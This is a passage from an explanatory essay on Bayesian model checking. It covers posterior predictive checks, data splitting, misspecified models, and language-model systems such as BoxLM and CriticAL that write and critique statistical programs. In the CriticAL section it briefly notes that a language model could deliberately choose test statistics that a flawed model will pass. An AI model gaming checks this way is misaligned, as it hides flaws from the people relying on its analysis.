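The alternative is to test each model directly against the data, without comparing it to a rival. Physicists at the start of the twentieth century knew that Newtonian physics had trouble explaining the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect, among other things, before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. A credence in Newtonian physics could have fallen only if another hypothesis had been available to gain the probability it lost.

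In practice, checking a model is not so distinct from comparing it with alternatives. Gelman concedes that anyone who decides what to look for has some alternative vaguely in mind. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2026) adds that if checks find fault with four models out of five, the models are already being compared. Still, it is much easier to suspect that failures come in bursts than to write a full probability model of bursts, and Bayes' rule can make the comparison only with the full model.

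### The posterior predictive check

Box's 1980 check compared the data with what the model predicts before any fitting, p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ. In 1984, Rubin compared the data with the fitted model instead, as Irwin Guttman had suggested in 1967. Gelman found the same method by accident in the late 1980s, while writing a thesis on image reconstruction under Rubin. The usual correction for testing a model on the data used to fit it didn't work, because light intensities can't be negative. He tried averaging the test over the posterior, and Rubin pointed out that this was a posterior predictive check. Gelman then wrote a paper with Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern, which several journals rejected before it was published in 1996.

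The procedure is the one applied to the web service. For data y, a model p(y | θ), a prior p(θ) and a test statistic T, the analyst draws values θ₁, …, θ_R from the posterior p(θ | y), simulates a dataset y_r^rep from each p(y | θ_r), and finds the share of these datasets in which T(y_r^rep) ≥ T(y). That share estimates the posterior predictive p-value,

p = Pr(T(y^rep) ≥ T(y) | y) = ∫ Pr(T(y^rep) ≥ T(y) | θ) p(θ | y) dθ.

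A value near 0 or 1 means that the fitted model rarely produces data like the real data, as measured by T. T can also depend on the parameters. A common choice is the average squared distance of the data from their predicted values, in units of the predicted variance. In that case, the procedure compares T(y_r^rep, θ_r) with T(y, θ_r) for each draw.

Gelman's own example is a run of twenty yes-or-no outcomes, 11000001111100000000. The model assumes that they are independent and share one probability θ of a 1, with a uniform prior. Seven of the outcomes are 1, so the posterior is Beta(8, 14). As with the web service, the posterior ignores the order of the data, so it can't show that the 1s are clumped. We can check for clumping by counting the switches between 0 and 1. The real sequence has 3, while sequences generated from the fitted model average 19 × 2 × E[θ(1 − θ)], or about 8.4. The two-sided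 p-value is 0.03.

### Choosing what to test

The number of 1s would have been a useless statistic here, much as the mean was for the web service. Gelman and Shalizi advise first thinking of an error that would spoil the inference you care about, then finding a statistic that this error would change.

Gelman gives an example from US congressional elections, where he used a regression to predict each district's result from earlier results and whether the incumbent was running again. To check for outliers, he calculated the share of districts where the prediction was off by more than 20% of the vote. The fitted model implied a share of 0.4%, but the actual share was 0.8% where the incumbent ran and 2.6% where the seat was open. This discrepancy probably wouldn't matter much to someone estimating the average swing, but it would badly mislead someone counting the seats at risk of an upset.

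Passing a check is harder to interpret than failing one, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test helps. A model passes a severe test for an error if it passes a check that would very probably have caught that error had it been present. This is close to what statisticians call power, the probability that a test rejects a wrong model, though Mayo's exact definition differs and depends on the observed data.

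*Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) shows how much a check's severity can depend on the statistic used. Li and Huggins simulated counts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 402, then fitted a Poisson model, which forces the variance to equal the mean. The posterior predictive check had almost no power when the statistic was the mean, even with 5,000 counts, but its power approached 1 when the statistic was the mean of the squared counts. Passing the check on the mean is therefore almost no evidence about bursts, whereas passing the check on the squared counts is decent evidence that there aren't many.

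In the comments under her blog post *Gelman at the PSA*, Mayo uses this idea to argue against credences too. She argues that it is easy to find a hypothesis that fits the data, so a rise in its probability is weak evidence for it if the rise was likely even with the hypothesis false. The web service's odds of 117,000 to 1 are open to this objection, because a steady run of low counts would have raised the odds of rate 2 over rate 5 whether or not failures followed a Poisson distribution.

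### Rich and poor voters

Gelman and Shalizi's main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his co-workers wanted to estimate how rich, middle-income and poor people voted in each of the fifty states. They coded income in five categories, from x = −2 for the lowest to x = 2 for the highest, and began with the model

Pr(votes Republican) = logit⁻¹(a_s + b x),

where the function logit⁻¹ turns log-odds into a probability. The number a_s lets each state s lean its own way, so it is high for Utah and low for California. The income slope b is the same everywhere. Going from the bottom income category to the top multiplies the odds of a Republican vote by e^(4b), in Mississippi and Connecticut alike.

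They then plotted the survey averages for each income category, state by state, against the fitted curves, and the curves didn't fit. So they replaced b with a separate slope b_s for each state. The new model showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The first model could not have shown this with any amount of survey data, because it used the same slope for every state.

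Bayes' rule mattered in the project because it made it possible to fit fifty slopes. States such as Mississippi and Connecticut had few respondents, and a Bayesian model can steady a small state's estimates by using data from the other states. Nobody in the project calculated the probability that either model was true.

After the 2008 election the wider model failed too, especially when the researchers tried to separate ethnic groups, and they had to let the effect of income follow a curve that could even change direction. After that revision, people in New York's second income category still seemed to support John McCain much more than those in the categories on either side. This bump was in the raw data, and the model had only partly smoothed it away. Gelman and Shalizi suggested looking at other surveys, since they may have learned all they could from this one.

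A defender of credences could say that a system with both models in its hypothesis space would have moved to the one with separate slopes by ordinary updating. I don't think Gelman and Shalizi need to deny this.

The wider model includes the first one as the special case where all the slopes are equal, so once someone has written down the wider model, its posterior shows whether one slope is enough. The graph prompted them to write it down.

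In an earlier project, on the redrawing of electoral districts, checking the model changed the conclusion. Gelman and the political scientist Gary King first assumed that redistricting shifted the partisan bias of every state legislature by the same amount, which meant fitting two parallel lines to the before-and-after data. Their graphs showed that the lines had different slopes. In the revised model, the main effect of redistricting was to reduce partisan bias, whichever party it had favoured.

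These are researchers' accounts of their own successes. It is hard to know how often checks mislead researchers because, as Gelman says, the published article usually contains only the final model and omits the ones that failed.

### A prior that data can contradict

In this approach, the prior is one of the model's assumptions. Gelman and Shalizi compare it to the penalty terms that engineers add to make a fitted curve less sensitive to quirks of the data. The prior that pulls a small state's slope towards the other states' slopes has this effect whether or not anybody believes it. The simulated datasets depend on the posterior, which depends on the prior, so a bad enough prior will show up as a misfit between the simulated and real data. Modelers therefore don't have to find the one objectively correct prior, a project whose record Gelman and Shalizi call "uninspiring".

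The two classic checks can disagree sharply about a prior, though. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, an email exchange that Gelman published on his blog, he and the epidemiologist Greenland argue over an example. The prior for a quantity is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement is 500. Box's check gives a p-value of about 1 in 3.5 million, because 500 is five standard deviations from the prior mean. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.49, because fitting moves the estimate to 499.95, very close to the measurement.

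Greenland thinks the second check has papered over an emergency. Perhaps someone typed the number wrongly, or made it up, and he would want to know before mixing it with any prior. Gelman answers that the fitted model is fine for predicting further measurements of the same quantity, so the right check depends on what the model is for. In the voting study, for instance, you could simulate:

- new voters in the same states, keeping each state's slope;
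- new states with new slopes, keeping the overall distribution of slopes;
- everything afresh, including that overall distribution, which is Box's check.

If the slopes really fell into two clusters but the model gave them a single bell curve, plenty of data from each state would still let the model estimate every slope accurately. The first kind of simulation would resemble the data, but the second would not.

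Gelman's answer holds if the measurement is sound, but only Box's check would lead anyone to question the measurement. Running both checks takes little effort for a system that takes in data no person has looked at. Gelman agrees that looking at both can be a good idea, though he won't call it an obligation.

Richard Morey and two colleagues raised a deeper objection, that if the prior isn't anybody's belief, it is unclear what the posterior means or why simulations from it should impress anyone. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, reply that strong assumptions are useful because they can be proved wrong by data in more ways. This explains why the simulations are worth running, but it is less help to somebody who has to act on the posterior. If such a model gives a 30% chance of failure, the chance is 30% if the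 model is right, but its makers think it isn't and can say only that it has survived the checks they ran.

### Using the data twice

The best-known objection to posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit the model and to test it. M. J. Bayarri and James Berger made this objection in 2000, as did James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valérie Ventura. If a model is correct, the p-value of a well-calibrated test is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so rejecting models with p below 0.05 rejects a correct model 5% of the time. Posterior predictive p-values cluster around 0.5 instead, because fitting has already pulled the model towards the data, and so wrong models tend to pass.

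Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through a case where the problem is total. The model says that n observations are normal with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The prior for μ is normal with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², and the test statistic is the average ȳ. Writing ρ for σ₀²/(σ₀² + σ²/n), the p-value is

p = 1 − Φ( (1 − ρ)(ȳ − μ₀) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ),

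where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As n grows, the top of the fraction shrinks like 1/n and the bottom like 1/√n, so the fraction goes to 0 and p goes to 0.5. This happens even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which has such extreme outliers that it has no mean at all.

Robins and his co-authors proposed correcting the p-value by running the check on many datasets simulated from the fitted model and seeing where the real p-value ranks among the results. The corrected p-values are spread evenly when the model is correct, but in this example they are also spread evenly when the data are Cauchy, because rescaling a p-value can't add information to it.

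Most of this criticism doesn't trouble Gelman. He treats the p-value as the probability, under the fitted model, that new data would exceed the observed data on some measure. If that measure is the average and the model reproduces it, the p-value should be 0.5. He already knows his models are false, so he has no interest in a test that rejects true models exactly 5% of the time. He writes that a check with no power measures a feature of the data that the model fits automatically.

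That reply is fair for the average, but it doesn't cover overfitting. Moran and colleagues fitted a regression with 100 predictors to 50 observations, varying how far the prior let the coefficients stray from zero. With a loose prior, the model matched the observations closely but got the coefficients badly wrong. The ordinary check gave p-values near 0.5 throughout. The model did fit those observations, as Gelman would say, but it would have predicted new cases poorly. Greenland makes the same point about classifiers, which look far more accurate than they are when people score them on their training data.

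A program that rejects its model when p falls below some threshold also needs a known rate of mistaken rejections. Gelman can do without one because he looks at graphs and uses his judgement.

### Checking against data the model hasn't seen

The obvious repair is to split the data. Moran and colleagues fit the model to one part, y^obs, simulate from it as before, and compare the simulations with the other part, y^new:

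p = Pr(T(y^rep) ≥ T(y^new) | y^obs, y^new).

For a broad class of statistics, these p-values are provably spread evenly between 0 and 1 when the model is correct and there is enough data. In the normal example, the check now depends on the difference between the averages of the two parts of the data. For normal data, that difference shrinks like 1/√n, as the model predicts. Averages of Cauchy data don't converge, so the difference doesn't shrink, and the probability that the check rejects the model approaches 1 as n grows. The check also rejected the overfitted regressions.

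Splitting the data leaves the model less to learn from and makes the answer depend on which observations end up in which part. Some statistics also make no sense on half a dataset. Li and Huggins, who came up with the same check independently, found a further limit. Suppose the model gets the average of the statistic right but its spread wrong, and let r be the ratio of the real standard deviation to the modelled one. As the amount of data grows, the power of a single split at the 5% level approaches 2Φ(−1.96/r) rather than 1.

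Li and Huggins's remedy is to cut the data into many blocks, run a split check within each, and test whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly. They suggest slightly fewer blocks than the square root of the number of observations, so 5,000 counts would make about 65 blocks of 77. The table gives the power of each check on a Poisson model when the statistic is the mean. The single-split figures come from the formula, and the others come from their simulations.

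| Real variance ÷ Poisson variance | Ordinary check | Single split | Many blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | below 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.006 | 1 |

The mean is a poor statistic for this purpose. With the squared counts instead, the ordinary check does well on the first row. Splitting the data protects people who choose a poor statistic or can't tell whether they have.

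Leaving out one observation at a time wastes less data. For each observation, the analyst refits the model to all the others and calculates what share of the predicted distribution lies below the real value. If the model is good, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, Tesso and Vehtari (2026) prove that the shares aren't independent, because any two fits use nearly the same data. Standard tests don't account for this and reject too few bad models. Tesso and Vehtari offer tests that account for the dependence and catch more bad models.

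*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) extends held-out checks to neural networks that generate images and other data from hidden variables. Engineers often train such a network with a simple bell-shaped prior over the hidden variables, then discard that prior and sample from the values the network infers for real data. Dutta and Moran use one part of the data to train the network, a second to estimate the distribution of the hidden variables, and a third to run the check. In a test on a simpler model, the true hidden variables formed two clusters, but the prior had only one. Samples from the prior failed the check, while samples from the estimated distribution passed. This suggests that a wrong prior need not make a system's output worse if the system no longer samples from it.

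### When a check fails, and when every check fails

With enough data, any false model fails. Suppose we fit a Poisson model to counts whose true variance is 5% above their mean. In Poisson data, the ratio of variance to mean varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about √(2/n). For 100 counts this is 0.14, so a ratio of 1.05 looks ordinary. For 10,000 counts it is 0.014, so the same ratio is 3.5 standard deviations above 1, and the model fails even though it is exactly as good as it was with 100 counts.

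Gelman and Shalizi accept this and say that their aim is to learn how the model fails and whether that matters for the job, not to show that it is false. Somebody planning on-call shifts would see from the ratio that the real spread is about 2.5% wider than the model's, and keep using the model. Li and Huggins suggest that the single split's insensitivity to small misfits can even be an advantage. But the statistics can't determine how large a misfit is tolerable, and in their rejoinder Gelman and Shalizi admit that they have no general rule and still struggle with the question in their own work.

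A failed check also doesn't identify what went wrong. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) discusses using neural networks to estimate the parameters of scientific simulators. A failure may mean that the simulator can't produce the real data, or only that the network estimated the parameters badly. Running the network on simulated data, where the analyst knows the true parameters, helps to tell the two apart. Even then, the check doesn't supply the next model. A well-chosen graph can suggest one, as the voting graphs did, but Gelman says he has to step outside his framework to decide whether and how to change a model, and an automated system would have to make that judgement itself.

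He also admits that he can't say exactly where one model ends and another begins. He is happy to use Bayes' rule to update a smooth prior on an unknown number θ. But if θ is restricted to whole numbers on a scale so fine, relative to the data, that the answers barely change, each value of θ could count as a separate model, and he has said that he doesn't give probabilities to separate models.

He defends himself by saying that nobody else has a coherent philosophy of statistics either. Subjective Bayesians need a prior that captures everything they know, and he argues that anyone who could write that down could also look at the data and write down the posterior without using statistics. But a person can hold a reasonable opinion about how often servers fail and still need a computer to work out how ten days of logs should change it.

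## Language models that write, fit and criticise statistical models

When a model fails a check, Gelman steps outside his framework to decide what to change. Since 2024, researchers have been using language models to make that decision, choose the test statistics and write the statistical model.

These systems rely on probabilistic programs, short pieces of code that describe the steps, some of them random, that might have produced the data. For the web service, such a program would draw a failure rate from the Gamma(2, 1) distribution and then each day's failures from a Poisson distribution with that rate. Software such as Stan or PyMC can fit most such programs automatically, so anyone who can write the code can try a model. Changing a couple of lines would replace the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which allows for bursts of failures.

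### BoxLM's loop

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, automated the whole cycle of proposing, fitting and criticising. They called their system BoxLM, after George Box. Each round goes like this:

1. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, receives a plot or table of the data, a description of it, the best programs from the previous round and written feedback on them. It writes several new programs.
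2. PyMC fits each program to the data.
3. The system scores each program by the log probability it gives to each observation when fitted to all the others.
4. A language model acting as critic compares the data with the means and variances that the best programs predict, and writes the feedback for the next round.

Earlier systems searched only among building blocks that experts had defined. One such system, the Automatic Statistician, describes a time series by adding and multiplying a few standard patterns. BoxLM did about as well on six time series when confined to similar patterns, but it could also write any program PyMC accepts.

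Li, Fox and Goodman tested this freedom on four real datasets for which the Stan community had written expert programs. GPT-4V might have seen these well-known datasets in training, so they added simulated versions, with and without informative labels, for 12 tests in all. BoxLM matched the expert program on nine.

Two of the three failures involved counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura. When the data were labelled as bird counts, GPT-4V used logistic growth, the textbook model of a population that rises towards a ceiling, but this population fell before it rose. On the real data, the expert program gave each year's count about twice as much probability on average as GPT-4V's program did. When the simulated counts had no labels, GPT-4V fitted a polynomial and came close to the expert program. The third failure occurred when labels were removed from simulated data about infant heart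 surgery, and GPT-4V stopped modelling differences between hospitals.

The critic had both the falcon counts and the predicted curve, but the loop still ended with a logistic growth model. Li, Fox and Goodman had fixed in advance the few summaries the critic used, and no step tested whether its criticisms were true.

### CriticAL

*CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by letting the language model choose the test statistics but not judge the results. GPT-4 Turbo read a description of the dataset and the code of the fitted program, but not the data or the predictions, and wrote test statistics as Python functions. For a model of radon levels in houses, one function subtracted the standard deviation of first-floor readings from that of basement readings.

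Ordinary code then runs a posterior predictive check with each function as the test statistic. The language model usually proposes 24 statistics, and if 24 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a correct statistical model would fail at least one 71% of the time. CriticAL therefore applies the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 24 tests, a statistic is significant at the 5% level only if its original p-value is below about 0.002. For each significant statistic, the language model writes a short criticism in plain English, which goes to the program that revises the statistical model.

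An experiment with artificial radon data showed the value of filtering critiques with statistical tests. Radon depended on the floor of the house and on uranium in the ground, but not on county or soil, which were also columns in the data. The starting model included only uranium. A language model without the tests, given the data and predictions as tables, recommended generic expansions of the starting model, and revisions based on its critiques often added every available column. CriticAL also produced 20 critiques, but only five were significant at the 1% level, and four of these correctly identified the missing floor variable. The fifth was that the model got the range of radon levels wrong. This was true but didn't suggest a remedy, and the reviser responded by adding columns indiscriminately.

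Li and colleagues measured CriticAL's false-alarm rate by running it on data simulated from the same kind of model it was checking. The rate stayed close to whatever threshold they chose. This is a little surprising, because reusing the data and applying the Bonferroni correction both tend to push the rate below the threshold, so the match might not be as close for other models. They also tested CriticAL on models that were wrong in a known way, such as a Poisson model of bursty counts. It caught more of these errors than a standard check of the mean and variance did at every false-alarm rate.

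The revised program beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of the real datasets from the Stan collection. This is probably 14 out of 17, since the reported percentages all fit a total of 17 datasets. The figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of several revisions for each dataset. CriticAL had a smaller advantage over a critic that reads only the program's code and gets no test results. Its revisions beat that critic's by two standard errors on 53% of the datasets, but lost by the same margin on 29%. Many of a statistical model's flaws are apparently visible in its code.

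Because CriticAL's language model isn't given the data, it is poor at suggesting transformations. It missed one for a dataset on mesquite bushes, where the statistical model could predict negative values for a quantity that can't be negative. The reviser also sometimes got the fix for a valid criticism wrong. The p-values protect only against false criticisms. They can't reveal a flaw if the language model never proposes the relevant statistic or deliberately picks tests that the statistical model will pass.

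### Checking predictions that come without a program

Language models can also predict without writing a program. If a prompt contains a few dozen film reviews labelled positive or negative, the model can label a new one, an ability known as in-context learning. This involves no explicit statistical model to check, but *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024) presents a way to run a predictive check without one.

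They treat the language model's predictions as the posterior predictive distribution of a Bayesian model that nobody has written down. An ordinary check would begin by drawing a parameter from the posterior, but a language model has no such parameter to offer. Since a long enough list of examples would pin the parameter down, they have the language model invent one:

1. Starting from n real examples, the language model generates further examples one at a time. Each such continuation stands in for one draw from the posterior.
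2. With the real and invented examples in its prompt, the model generates a replicate dataset of n new examples.
3. Code calculates how improbable the model finds the replicate and a set of held-out real examples, using the average negative log probability per token. A token is a word or part of one.
4. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of replicates that are at least as improbable as the held-out examples.

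A low p-value means that the model assigns lower probability to the real examples than to the examples it generates, which is a reason not to trust it with the task. Jesson and colleagues prove that with infinitely many generated examples, this p-value equals the posterior predictive p-value. The proof assumes, among other things, that the order of the examples makes no difference to the model, which is at best approximately true of language models.

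They tried the check on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The model did well at judging film reviews and sorting news by topic, but barely beat guessing at deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether two medical questions mean the same thing. For one pair of questions about dementia, it wrongly answered "different" half the time. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt and 10 invented ones, the check was better than chance at telling tasks the model could do from those it couldn't, at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. Without the invented examples, the check needed less computation and was less likely to reject a task the model could do, but more likely to miss one it couldn't.

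Doing better than chance on four tasks is weak evidence. Each check used only 20 replicates, so the p-value moved in steps of 0.05 and the two strictest thresholds gave identical results. The calculation also averages over all the tokens in an example, of which the label is only a small part. A low p-value could therefore mean that the model assigns low probability to the text of medical questions, whether or not it can compare them.

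### Writing and repairing programs in 2026

The 2024 experiments used language models that are now several generations old. Later systems keep the loop but change parts of it. *RefineStat* (2025) works with small language models, which rewrite the prior or the likelihood when diagnostics fail. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) has a language model repeatedly modify a population of programs, and derives more new programs from those that give the data higher probability. *automodel* (2026) packages the procedure as reusable instructions for general coding agents, but does not try to show that this approach outperforms specialised systems.

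The best evidence on how well recent models write such programs comes from *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave nine language models descriptions of statistical tasks that didn't hint at the right distribution, then compared the resulting programs with correct ones on held-out data. Of the programs that ran, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's were misspecified, compared with 24% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 34% of GPT-5.1's and 47% of the older GPT-4o mini's. Conventional software tests, which check that a program runs and returns numbers of the right shape, caught none of the misspecified programs. The descriptions withheld information that the data would have revealed, so a human expert working from them would have made some of the same mistakes.

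A combination of posterior predictive checks and other diagnostics detected 62% of 200 programs with deliberate errors, without access to a correct program. It also flagged 2% of the correct programs. Detection rose to 78% when the system could compare each program with the best of a small library of standard models. One of the diagnostics, simulation-based calibration, detected only 5% on its own. It simulates data from the model's own prior and tests whether the fitting software recovers the parameters, so a model can pass even if it looks nothing like the real data.

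Xu and colleagues then asked language models to repair programs with errors that were invisible in the code, such as using a Poisson distribution for bursty counts. The table shows how many repairs four of the models completed in 12 attempts under each of three kinds of feedback.

| Model | Told only that there may be an error | Told that all software tests pass | Given the statistical check results |
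|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 4 | 12 |

These counts are noisy because there were so few attempts. Across all the models, with 228 attempts for each kind of feedback, the repair rates were 36%, 27% and 46%. Telling the models that a program had passed software tests lowered the repair rate, presumably because they then left bad programs unchanged. The weakest models couldn't use a correct diagnosis to find a better distribution. GPT-5.5 did just as well without a diagnosis, so check results may matter less for the strongest models.

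Seven of the models repaired their own faulty programs in 84% of cases when given the check results, compared with 71% when given a review by another language model. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fixed all of its faulty programs when told only that there might be an error, but only 71% when given the check results.

The system still misses some errors, as a statistician would expect. Xu and colleagues mostly tracked the mean, the spread, the maximum and the number of zeros. One error in how a program turned its predictors into probabilities or rates barely affected these statistics, and the system caught it only 26% of the time, even with a correct program for comparison. A model whose predictions are too vague can also pass, because almost any data would be consistent with them.

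Two papers from October 2026 aim to make criticism depend less on what the critic notices. In *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), code searches the statistical model's errors for trends and describes what it finds to the language model in words, on the grounds that language models handle named patterns better than tables of numbers. The critics in that paper were Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, so the weakness with tables may be smaller in current models. *Model Criticism via Stochastic Optimization* (2026) removes the need to choose a statistic. It fits the model to part of the data, compares how often the held-out data fall in different regions with how often the model predicts they will, and reports where the two differ.

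### Is the explicit model worth having?

If a language model can predict directly from examples, writing and fitting a program could be wasted effort. *BoxingGym* (2025) introduced a set of simulated environments in which an agent chooses experiments, observes the outcomes and tries to explain them. It found no consistent benefit from giving a language model a statistical model to work with.

Results from 2026 are more favourable. Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only to propose new programs, and calls on it when the current best program predicts a new experiment badly or fits the collected data poorly. In one simulated enzyme reaction, the program failed this check after the sixth and fifteenth experiments, and a formula added the second time cut the error sharply. On simulated chemistry, diabetic patients and neurons, the fitted programs predicted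 better than GPT-5.6 Luna did directly, even when it had the same experimental data. Murphy cautions that the two approaches didn't use equal computing effort, since his system spends most of its time on numerical fitting. An agent could also use the fitted programs for planning.

Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, looked at where the advantage comes from. For each simulated system they collected 20 observations. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 11 formulas after seeing ten of these, and the researchers added the true one. They then compared four ways of predicting new cases:

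| Who chooses the formula | Who sets its parameters | Error relative to direct prediction | True formula chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: Opus 5.5 predicts directly | Nobody | 1 | – |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 79% |
| Opus 5.5 | Bayesian fitting | 0.37 | 79% |
| Bayes' rule | Bayesian fitting | 0.21 | 85% |

Using an explicit formula reduced the error even when Opus 5.5 did everything itself, and the full numerical treatment reduced it by a factor of 4.7. But results varied widely between tasks. On the BoxingGym tasks, Opus 5.5 picked the true formula only 19% of the time, while Bayes' rule picked it 63% of the time. Carefully fitting the formula Opus 5.5 picked gave predictions 39% worse than direct prediction. On a set of invented physical laws, Opus 5.5 picked the true formula more often than Bayes' rule did, 90% of the time against 79%.

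The Bayesian choice in the last row uses the odds between models, which Gelman and Shalizi distrust because they can depend on an arbitrary prior. The odds worked well here on the whole, but the true formula was always on the list. In the complete system nobody adds the true formula, and Yuh and colleagues say that the probabilities apply only to the current list. They send the language model both these probabilities and each formula's pattern of errors, which can suggest a formula that isn't on the list. In two sets of tasks, final predictions were most accurate with both kinds of feedback and least accurate with neither. A system with both credences over known models and a separate signal that they all fit badly seems to do better than a system with only one of these.

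All of these tasks are simulations, and Yuh and colleagues could score exact recovery only for laws that their system could express as formulas, which favours explicit models. *auto-psych* provides a harder test by studying human behaviour. Its agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, studied which of two coin-flip sequences people think looks more random. In three separate runs, they designed online experiments, recruited 40 participants for each of three rounds, and revised their models after a critic had tried eight test statistics.

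Each of the three runs started with the same four models from the psychological literature and ended with a new model that fitted that run's data better, though only slightly in the third run. Over the data from all three runs, the best new model captured 83% of the variation that any model could have explained.

The three runs produced different explanations of why people answer as they do. In two, the explanation was that people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. In the third, it was that people weigh how likely a fair coin is to have produced the sequence, and distrust sequences whose heads and tails are too evenly balanced. The winning models made similar predictions, so a predictive check on the existing data would have little power to distinguish them. Someone would have to run another experiment, using sequences for which the models' predictions differ.

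## What happens when none of the hypotheses is true

In the simulations where Bayes' rule picked formulas better than Claude Opus 5.5 did, the researchers had always included the true formula on the list. Outside a simulation, nobody can be sure of doing that. The two designs differ most in what a system should do when none of its hypotheses is true, and mathematical results describe what Bayes' rule does in that case.

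### Nearly certain and far off

Suppose a coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 flips, and a system considers only two hypotheses, that the heads rate is 0.4 or that it is 0.8, with a prior of 0.5 each. Each head halves the odds for 0.4 over 0.8, and each tail triples them. The final odds for 0.4 are 3^400 / 2^600, or about 17 billion to 1.

At a rate of 0.4, though, 1,000 tosses should give about 400 heads, with a standard deviation of 15.5, so the observed 600 is about 13 standard deviations too high. A posterior predictive check on the number of heads fails because nearly all the simulated datasets have between 350 and 450.

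Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out the general pattern. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up on the hypotheses closest to the truth, where "closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the real process produces outcome x with probability q(x), and hypothesis θ gives it probability p(x | θ), the divergence is

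D(θ) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x | θ) ].

This is the average amount of log-probability that someone loses by predicting with θ instead of the truth. It is zero only if θ matches the truth exactly, and it becomes very large if θ gives almost no probability to something that often happens. If the coin's true rate is 0.6,

D(0.4) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.0811

D(0.8) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.1047.

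Both hypotheses miss the true rate by 0.2, but 0.8 has the larger divergence because tails come up twice as often as it predicts. The difference is about 0.02356 per toss, or 23.56 over 1,000 tosses, and e^23.56 is the 17 billion.

Berk assumed independent observations. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended it to data in which each observation can depend on all the earlier ones. Shalizi replaces D(θ) with the divergence per observation in the long run,

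h(θ) = lim (1/t) E[ ln ( p(X₁, …, X_t) / f_θ(X₁, …, X_t) ) ],

where p is the true probability of the data and f_θ is the probability under θ. After t observations, the posterior density at θ is roughly its prior density times e^(−t(h(θ) − h\*)), where h\* is the smallest divergence available in the hypothesis space.

The posterior therefore depends on how much worse θ is than the best hypothesis, and h\* drops out. But h\* measures how bad the best hypothesis is, which is what a check against the data detects. It also limits how quickly a test can expose that hypothesis as false. For the coin, h\* is 0.0811, and the chance of 600 or more heads at a rate of 0.4 is at most e^(−81.1), less than one in 10^35.

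### Why the closest hypothesis can be the wrong one to use

If a coin's true rate of heads is 0.6, a system that believes the rate is 0.4 and has to bet a dollar on the next toss at even odds will choose tails. It expects to gain 20 cents but loses 20 cents on average. If it had believed the rate was 0.8, which is further from the truth by Kullback-Leibler divergence, it would have chosen heads and gained 20 cents on average. The two hypotheses tie on the Brier score at 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5.

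A small change in the data can also reverse the near-certainty. With 620 heads instead of 600, the odds would have been about 215,000 to 1 for 0.8. A coin with a true rate of 0.6 gives enough heads to favour 0.8 in about 19% of 1,000-toss runs. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses a more extreme case, a fair coin with hypotheses of 0.2 and 0.8. Both hypotheses are equally wrong, but in about a third of 1,000-toss runs the odds favour one of them by more than 10^19 to 1. Berk had already shown that when several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior may never settle.

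Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees had long suspected that their posterior probabilities were too high. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) traces this to comparing models that are nearly equally wrong, where Bayes' rule tends to give one of them a high probability. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in prominent work in macroeconomics and neuroscience.

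### A regression that goes wrong

The coin example is very simplified, with only two hypotheses, but Grünwald and van Ommen also got bad results from ordinary linear regression. In their simulations, an outcome depended on four of 50 input variables, plus noise. The prior assigned probabilities to how many variables to include, and the model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere. When the variance was in fact constant, Bayesian regression worked very well.

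They then replaced about half the data points with "easy" ones, where every input and the outcome were exactly zero, and doubled the noise variance in the rest. The hypothesis space still contained the right four variables with the right coefficients, and the easy points lay exactly on the true regression line.

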